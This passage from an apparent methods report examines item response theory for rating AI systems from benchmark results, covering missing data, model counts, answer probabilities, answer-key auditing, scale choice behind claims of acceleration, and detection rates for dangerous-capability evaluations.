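These simulations favour the 2PL model in two ways. Kang generated the results with the 2PL formula, so the fitted model was guaranteed to have the right form. Kang also arranged the missing results to favour weak systems, which faced mostly easy tasks while strong systems faced hard ones. The simulations show how badly averages can fail when results are missing in this pattern, but not how often the pattern occurs in real data. They also leave out simpler remedies, such as averaging over shared tasks, which corrected the order in CAISI's data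 when one score was missing.

Rank correlation also ignores the distances between systems, which a trend depends on. If products with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 all faced Kang's six attacks, they would average 41%, 66%, 89% and 99%. These averages rank the products correctly, but the last gain is less than half as large as either of the others, so a chart of them would show a slowdown even though ability rose in equal steps. Ho and colleagues did test growth rates in their simulations of acceleration, but they too used the same formula to generate the scores and to fit them.

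### Why AI results differ from school examinations

Kang's simulations had at most 12 systems but 100 to 1,000 trials of each system on each task, whereas real benchmarks often record a single pass or failure. Jiang and colleagues tested IRT under more realistic conditions. They took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three IRT models, and compared four fitting methods in 18,000 conditions.

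AI benchmarks have many questions but few test-takers, such as CAISI's 35 models, so difficulty estimates are imprecise. With N models, the standard error of a difficulty estimate is at least 2/√N log-odds units, which is 0.4 with 25 models, 0.2 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. Extra questions don't reduce this error, and each one adds parameters to estimate.

Models' abilities may also form clusters, whereas standard methods often assume a bell curve. Suppose half the models have an ability of −2 and half an ability of 2, and every weak model fails a certain question while every strong one passes it. A difficulty of −1 and a difficulty of 1 fit these results equally well. If the slope is 4, a new model with an ability of 0 would pass 98% of the time if the difficulty is −1, but 2% of the time if it is 1. Testing more models at −2 and 2 would distinguish the two difficulties only slowly, because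 even in the group closer to the true difficulty, only about 2% of models would break the pattern. A single model with an ability near 0 would be much more informative.

Two of the four fitting methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), are well established. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while it estimates the questions' parameters. MCMC draws thousands of plausible sets of values for all the parameters. Variational inference is faster than MCMC because it approximates the plausible values with simple curves. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fourth method, which trains one neural network for models and another for questions and combines their outputs with an IRT formula. The paper applied it to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. A 2PL fit to that many questions has almost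 84,000 question parameters.

Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that can handle the size may give unreliable question parameters and rankings when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. The simulated models followed an IRT formula, so these failures come from the fitting and not from a wrong theory of ability. Averages of complete results already give a good ranking, so an evaluator with complete results for a few dozen models may get a worse ranking from an elaborate IRT fit than from a plain average.

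### How many models are enough

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) simulated between 2 and 128 AI models answering 100 questions. With pass-or-fail results, the 1PL model needed at least 64 AI models to estimate difficulties about as well as it could from two whose probabilities of answering correctly were known. The 2PL model needed 128 AI models to come close to its own probability-based version.

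Even 64 is a low minimum, because it leaves a standard error of at least 0.25 for each difficulty. The result with two models is also optimistic, because the simulated probabilities followed the formula almost exactly, with a typical error of 1 percentage point. A real model's probabilities may not follow it as closely.

Besides counting the models, evaluators can check the data and the 1PL fit in several ways that *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes. They can count the questions that nearly all models pass or fail, and the models that pass or fail nearly all questions. They can also sort the models and questions by overall pass rate and see whether the results are consistent with a single order of difficulty. If they use MCMC, separate runs should give the same estimates. When results are missing, the systems must also have enough tasks in common. Kang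 required at least two tasks per system and three systems per task, but those minimums relied on many trials for each system-task pair.

### Using answer probabilities

A language model answering a multiple-choice question usually assigns a probability to each option. One model might give the right option 95% and another 55%. Both choose correctly, so an ordinary test gives them the same score.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, published a method in November that combines such probabilities with ordinary passes and failures. It keeps the 2PL log-likelihood, but lets the result y be a fraction:

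contribution of one answer = y × a(θ − b) − log(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

A pass still gets a y of 1 and a failure 0, but a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.7 gets 0.7. The fit works if the probabilities equal the 2PL prediction on average, however they vary around it.

In simulations with 100 questions, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models whose results were recorded only as passes and failures. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 pass/fail models. The ability estimates for the first 100 models improved only a little, because each estimate depends mainly on that model's own answers.

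Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had probabilities. When they added models with only passes and failures, the estimates at first got worse. The fit weights every observation equally, so the noisier results reduced the influence of the more precise ones. For future work, Takayama and Shimizu suggest weighting observations by precision.

Takayama and Shimizu also applied the method to MMLU. They had only probabilities for 6,465 models, only passes and failures for 57, and both for 22. For those 22 models, the passes and failures tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities did. If a model assigns a 60% probability to the right option and always picks the most probable option, it will be right every time, but its probability counts as only 0.6. When they replaced the probabilities with each model's top choice, the average scores from the two sources became much closer.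 The remaining differences varied between models and subjects.

This kind of difference could distort a trend. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to report. If a chart used probabilities for old models and pass/fail results for new ones, the change in format would look like progress.

A hacking task has no list of options, but an evaluator can run it many times and use the pass rate as the fraction. Repeated runs make each model's result more precise but don't add independent models, so a task that happens to suit the few models tested will still look too easy.

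### Following a model through training

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested ratings on real models whose abilities should have been rising. They fitted a 2PL model to published results for 102 language models, then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. A good measure should rise steadily during training and predict how a model ranks on another benchmark that tests the same skill.

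Hofmann and colleagues compared the average score on random questions with two ability estimates, one from random questions and one from questions chosen one at a time to be as informative as possible. The table shows the average number of places by which the predicted rank was wrong. It also shows noise, which is roughly the total distance a score moved up and down over training divided by its net change, so a perfectly steady rise would have a noise of about 1.

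| Questions per benchmark | Measure | Average, random questions | Ability, random questions | Ability, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank error | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | Rank error | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | Rank error | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 10 | Noise | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Noise | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Noise | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Predicted ranks improved mostly because ability was estimated instead of averaging scores, though the improvement was small with 500 questions. Noise fell mostly because the questions were chosen rather than drawn at random. With 500 random questions, the ability estimates were slightly noisier than the averages, so replacing averages with ability estimates doesn't by itself make a trend smoother.

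Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that chosen questions lost their advantage over random ones sooner in their safety tests, but their aim was to predict a model's full raw score, which random questions estimate directly.

Choosing questions also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, one model's average score no longer rose clearly in the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability kept improving. The method avoided faulty questions, which tend to have shallow slopes. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a chosen set.

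These gains depend on the 102 models used for calibration. If all 102 failed two questions, the results cannot show which is harder, so the difficulty estimates for such questions are mostly guesswork. A model stronger than those 102, as new frontier models often are, would soon reach these questions. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly.

### Predicting results from few questions

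Truong and colleagues tested whether abilities could help developers choose training data. A developer can train small models on several mixtures of data and use the results to predict which mixture would produce the best large model. They used results from 25 mixtures and models of up to one billion parameters. They estimated the questions' parameters from five mixtures, then tested models trained on the other 20 mixtures, using only 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, or 500 of the 37,682 questions. For each pair of mixtures, they predicted which would give the higher accuracy at one billion parameters and checked the prediction against the actual result.

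The baseline was the usual method of fitting curves to whole-benchmark scores. Using answer probabilities, the IRT method matched the best version of the baseline on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It found no useful trend on the other three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), which Truong and colleagues attribute to the questions being too similar. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a science test on which the method worked well. The main advantage of the IRT method was therefore that it needed only about 1% of the questions to give equal or better predictions on seven of the ten benchmarks.

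Abilities measured on easy questions also predicted how scores on hard questions would rise with more training computation. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would like to make such forecasts, but Truong and colleagues already knew how difficult the hard questions were from other models' results. Nobody has this information for a set of cyberattacks that no model has completed.

In a smaller experiment, they predicted the chance that a model would solve a problem at least once in many attempts, which is also relevant to attackers. If the chance per attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

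1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model's probability p of solving a problem is one in 500. An evaluator who makes 50 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and would then estimate p as zero. But someone who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. An IRT fit can give a small positive estimate even after 50 failures, because it also uses the model's results on other problems and other models' results on this one. In Truong and colleagues' tests with 50 attempts per problem, IRT predictions were more accurate than the usual estimate for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. But they had removed the problems with extremely low success rates, where a false zero would matter most.

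### Finding faulty questions

IRT can also help evaluators find wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on almost 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They fitted a four-parameter model:

chance of matching the answer key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model agrees with the answer key, and d is the chance that an extremely able one does. Each question was fitted twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the fit with d set to 0 is better, more able models are less likely to agree with the key, so the key may be wrong.

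Of the 200 questions this method ranked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, compared with 72.5% when Land and Bikel looked for low slopes in a plain 2PL fit. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten most able models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%, or about seven fewer mislabelled questions than the IRT method found.

Its advantage also depended on the number of models. The table shows the share of faulty questions among the 100 most suspicious.

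| Models | Four-parameter IRT | Disagreement among the ten most able |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models the advantage had almost disappeared, and with seven the simpler count was better.

These percentages come from the judgments of another AI model, GPT-5.4, because Land and Bikel could not have people check every question. GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models on both sides, then decided which answer keys were wrong. If strong models share a mistaken belief, they could make a correct key look wrong, and GPT-5.4 could agree. The method also flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions that experts had carefully checked. On such questions, weak models may guess while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore recommend human review of flagged questions.

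The same data showed a possible sign of contamination. One model, trained to judge answer quality, agreed with 78% of the answer keys the method had flagged, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

### Which method suits which data

The table applies these results to the choices an evaluator faces. "Few" means fewer than about 64 models and "many" means more than about 100, assuming each model has one pass-or-fail result per question. Using repeated runs or answer probabilities can lower these thresholds.

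| Results | Models | Task difficulty | Method favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Few | Similar or varied | Raw average for the order, 1PL for the distances |
| Complete | Many | Varied | 2PL, though a long test's average gives a similar order |
| Missing at random | Few or many | Similar | Raw average |
| Missing, with weak systems tested on easier tasks | Few | Varied | 1PL, or an average over shared tasks if there are enough |
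| Missing, with weak systems tested on easier tasks | Many | Varied | 2PL |
| Short test of a new model | Many already tested | Varied | 2PL with questions chosen for the new model |
| Complete or missing | Few or many | Nearly all tasks too easy or too hard | Neither, until the evaluator adds more suitable tasks |

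## Whether a bend in the trend belongs to the models or to the scale

A rating method can rank every system correctly and still give a false picture of progress, because a trend also depends on the distances between ratings. Suppose the best system's ability is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years. An evaluator can replace these numbers with their exponentials or their logarithms, which changes the distances between the systems but not their order.

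| Year | Ability | Exponential of ability | Logarithm of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 1.4 |

If four successive systems have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress seems steady. The exponentials of those abilities rise by 4.7, 12.7 and 34.5, so progress seems to be speeding up, while their logarithms rise by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, so it seems to be slowing down. Both are order-preserving transformations, meaning the better system always gets the higher number, and such transformations can straighten or bend almost any rising trend.

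Test results can't show which scale is right, because the scales also make the same predictions. If S is the exponential of a system's ability and T is the exponential of a task's difficulty, the 1PL formula becomes

chance of passing = S / (S + T)

Under the original formula, a system with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1. Exponentiating both values gives 7.4 and 2.7, and 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7) is also 73%. Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, argued that the same holds for every stretching and squeezing of the scale. Each test-taker keeps the same chance of success on each question, so the model fits exactly as well as before. Van der Linden concluded that even Rasch's scale is only ordinal, meaning it shows order but not distance.

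### The curve behind the distances

IRT ratings have definite distances between them because the evaluator assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve. The next table shows how other curves would change those distances for a system that scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same test in four successive years. The gain in ability from the first year to the second counts as 1.

| Assumed curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
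|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided, slow to leave 0% and quick to reach 100% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Lopsided, quick to leave 0% and slow to reach 100% | 1 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

All four curves fit the scores from a single test perfectly, but data from several tests of different difficulty can sometimes rule one out, because the same curve has to fit them all. Chess ratings originally used the normal curve, which gives a player 800 points behind about a 0.2% chance of winning, compared with 1% for the logistic curve. Chess switched to the logistic curve because upsets were more common than the normal curve predicted, according to the 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

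AI benchmarks provide much less evidence of this kind. The curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where benchmark scores are noisy, and Ho and colleagues found that straight lines fitted their data as well as logistic curves did. The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem, because a different curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models. It treats the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape as a more serious problem. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the results determine only the order of the models.

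Rank order alone is a poor measure of the pace of progress because it depends on how many models are released. If a company releases one much better model after six months, the top rank rises by one place, but it would rise by a hundred if the company had reached the same model through a hundred small upgrades, each released separately.

### The case for log-odds

Defenders of the logistic scale can reply that its distances measure changes in the odds of success. Under the 1PL model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing any task by 2.7. If ability rises steadily by one unit a year, these odds multiply by 2.7 every year. An upward bend means that they have started to multiply faster, which is true however the results are charted.

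Two people's abilities can't be combined and measured together the way two objects can be weighed together to check that their weights add up. Conjoint measurement, a theory from the 1960s, shows how to work out distances from the order of results alone when two factors combine to produce each result. For example, suppose system A does better on task 1 than B does on task 2, and B does better on task 3 than C does on task 1. If ability minus difficulty determines the results, A must do better on task 3 than C does on task 2. When enough conditions like this one hold, only one spacing of abilities and difficulties fits the results, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

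In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that Rasch's model puts this theory into practice. They used records of 490 released prisoners, scored on nine items such as drug history and employment, to estimate who would complete parole successfully. One set of estimates assumed the logistic curve. The other came from a program that searched for the rising curve that best allowed the effects of people and items to add up. The two sets correlated at 0.997, so the logistic assumption had hardly affected the distances. But the difficulty of six of the nine items changed with people's ability, which the model does not allow. AI evaluators could make such checks more directly by running each system on each task many times.

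The defence is strongest as a claim about what the ratings describe. It does not make log-odds the only correct scale, because their spacing is unique only if ability and difficulty are combined by subtraction. Dividing the exponential of ability by the exponential of difficulty describes the same results. The defence also depends on equal slopes. In Epoch AI's index, where slopes differ, one unit of ability multiplies the odds by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and by 1.6 on one with a slope of 0.5.

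Even a perfect scale for test results would not necessarily measure what people care about. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it a thousand times better at programming. Epoch AI considers its index linear, meaning a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it also says that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to the index.

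### The same dispute over school tests

Education researchers have had this problem for decades. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), Lord found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in six sets of test data. He then showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removed the pattern. The pattern could therefore equally be a property of the questions or of the scale.

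*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) showed how much this can affect a trend. Earlier research had found that the gap in reading scores between black and white American children grew quickly in the first years of school. Bond and Lang searched for order-preserving transformations of the scores that would make this growth as small or as large as possible. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, from a national survey of more than 11,000 children.

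| Scale | Start of kindergarten | End of third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published scale | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Scale with the least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Scale with the most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Scale on which early scores best predict later ones | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Every scale shows a substantial gap by third grade, but the gap's growth ranges from almost none to nearly twice the published figure. In a second survey, the gap rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on the published scale. On the scale that best matched children's scores on an earlier vocabulary test, the gap fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19.

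It is hard to say what a natural scale would be, though the extreme ones may look contrived. A child might learn to recite the alphabet, then to recognise letters, then to read. Counting each as one step assumes they are equally valuable. Bond and Lang suggest choosing the scale by its relation to an outcome that matters, such as earnings, and later used adult outcomes to rescale childhood scores. Evaluators could similarly tie AI ratings to a practical result, such as how much expert time a system saves, though the trend would then describe that result rather than capability in general.

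### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about AI progress don't depend on the distances between ratings. The table covers the case where the ratings are accurate and only the scale changes.

| Claim | After an order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|
| Model A ranks above model B | Still true |
| Today's best open model matches a closed model from last March | Still true |
| A model passes half of a named set of tasks | Still true |
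| The step from A to B was larger than the later step from B to C | Can become false |
| Progress was twice as fast after 2024 as before | Can become false |
| If the straight trend continues, it will reach a certain level in 2028 | Can change by months or years |

CAISI's lags in months therefore depend less on the scale than its gaps in Elo points do. A lag can still depend on the scale if the model scores between two earlier models. Their ranking establishes only that the matching date lies between the two earlier releases, and estimating it more exactly requires the distances between the scores.

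Forecasts are fragile because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another. In the opening example, extending the line of abilities gives 5 in the fifth year. Someone who plotted the exponentials of those abilities and expected another gain of 34.5 would predict 89.1, which corresponds to an ability of 4.5.

Time horizons have the same weakness, even though an hour is a familiar unit. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before it tests for acceleration, so a steady doubling appears as a straight line. In plain hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, was larger than all earlier progress combined. Both charts are correct, but a reader has to know which one "acceleration" refers to.

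An evaluator can safely compare two speeds if both cover the same stretch of the scale. If one country's models took eight months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another country's took 12, the first country was faster on every scale. A test for acceleration compares an earlier stretch with a later one, so its result depends on how long each stretch is on the chosen scale. This applies to both Anthropic's and Epoch AI's slope ratios.

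### Drift along a chain of tests

Errors in the scale can also build up. To link two tests, an evaluator has to estimate a shift and a stretch that put their difficulties on a common scale. *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (1982) reviews a classical method that chooses them so that the shared questions have the same average difficulty and the same spread on both tests. An error in the shift moves every later rating by the same amount, which looks like a sudden jump, while an error in the stretch rescales every later gain, which looks like a change of pace. If five successive links each stretch the scale by 5% too much, gains after the fifth link look 28% larger than equal gains before the first.

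A joint fit, such as Epoch AI's, estimates all the links between tests at once but still depends on them. Evaluators can strengthen these links by running old models on new tests.

More data won't help explain a bend in the trend if newer tests measure a different skill from older ones. Suppose models gain one unit a year in general knowledge and two units a year in programming. If the early benchmarks test knowledge and the later ones test programming, the rate of progress will appear to double on the combined scale, even though models haven't started improving faster at either skill.

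*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that something like this may explain the bend in Epoch AI's index in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's fit puts on large values.

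Rescaling with Lord's transformation changes both the growth trend and the benchmarks' slopes. Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Dividing all later gains by 1.9 would straighten the trend but make the newer benchmarks about 2.8 times as steep as the older ones. Stretching the later part of the scale until old and new benchmarks were equally steep would instead raise recent growth to more than 22 points a year. A benchmark entirely on one side of the bend fits all these versions equally well. Only the few benchmarks that give informative scores to models on both sides can show which version is better. WeirdML covers an unusually wide range and showed no acceleration, but it has little data from before the reasoning models.

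The essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may simply separate models more sharply, in which case the fit handles them correctly. Most of the tested models are also recent and score so high on the old benchmarks that the old benchmarks' slopes are hard to estimate.

METR's horizons bend at about the same time, but according to the essay, this may not be independent confirmation. The horizons accelerate roughly when systems finish METR's very short tasks and start to make progress on longer ones. A long task may require a system to get many steps right in a row. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a leap on long tasks.

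That leap is real for someone who wants to know what AI can do unaided, because a long task is useful only when all its steps succeed. There is strong evidence that models became much better at programming and mathematics after 2024. The evidence that general capability started to grow almost twice as fast is weaker, because that result depends on the distances on the scale and on the mix of tests.

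### Warnings need tests near the danger

A safety threshold defined by particular tasks does not depend on distances along a scale. If a model completes half of a set of 40 cyberattacks, that result is the same whichever scale the evaluator uses. But the warning comes in time only if the evaluator has tasks of the right difficulty before models reach that level.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when tests are missing or poor. In their model, an AI system has a true level of danger that rises over time, and evaluators estimate it by the highest level that any test has demonstrated. Tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. Each part of the scale has a detection rate r, which is higher where the tests are better. Once the true level y has passed a threshold y*, the chance that evaluators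 have missed the crossing is

chance of a miss = e^(−r × (y − y*))

If r changes between the threshold and the true level, the exponent is the sum of r times the width of each part of that range. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the true level has reached 10. With r at 0.5 throughout, the chance of a miss is e^−2.5, or 8%. If there are fewer tests above level 6 and r falls to 0.1 there, the exponent is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to e^−0.9, or 41%. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold up into the poorly tested part, the chance of a miss rose above 80%.

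Poor tests can also put a bend in the estimated trend. Suppose the detection rate is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it. As the true level rises from 6 to 10, the average estimate from the model's formula rises only from 5.5 to 6.4. On a plot of the estimates, progress would appear to have nearly stopped, though the danger was growing as fast as before.

If all the good tests are above the threshold, evaluators will probably detect a crossing eventually, but they will see little of the approach and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that a late start is expensive, because evaluators have to build the same tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

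The percentages are illustrations. Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Their model also treats danger as a single quantity, although an attack may need several abilities at once. Later work has filled some of the gaps. Ho and colleagues' simulations of acceleration included false alarms, which were common, and METR has added longer tasks to its suite.

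Evaluators could use a general index as a warning where specific tests are scarce, but only if they have shown that it predicts the particular danger. They would have to estimate the relation from models with results on both the index and the dangerous tasks, then check it on later models left out of the estimate. Such a relation can fail. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly equal general scores, but Mythos 5 was clearly better at building attacks. Evaluators also cannot estimate the relation if every model so far has failed all the dangerous tasks. The essay recommends relying instead on concrete signs of each risk, which for cyberattacks include recorded incidents, newly discovered software flaws and the price of insurance.
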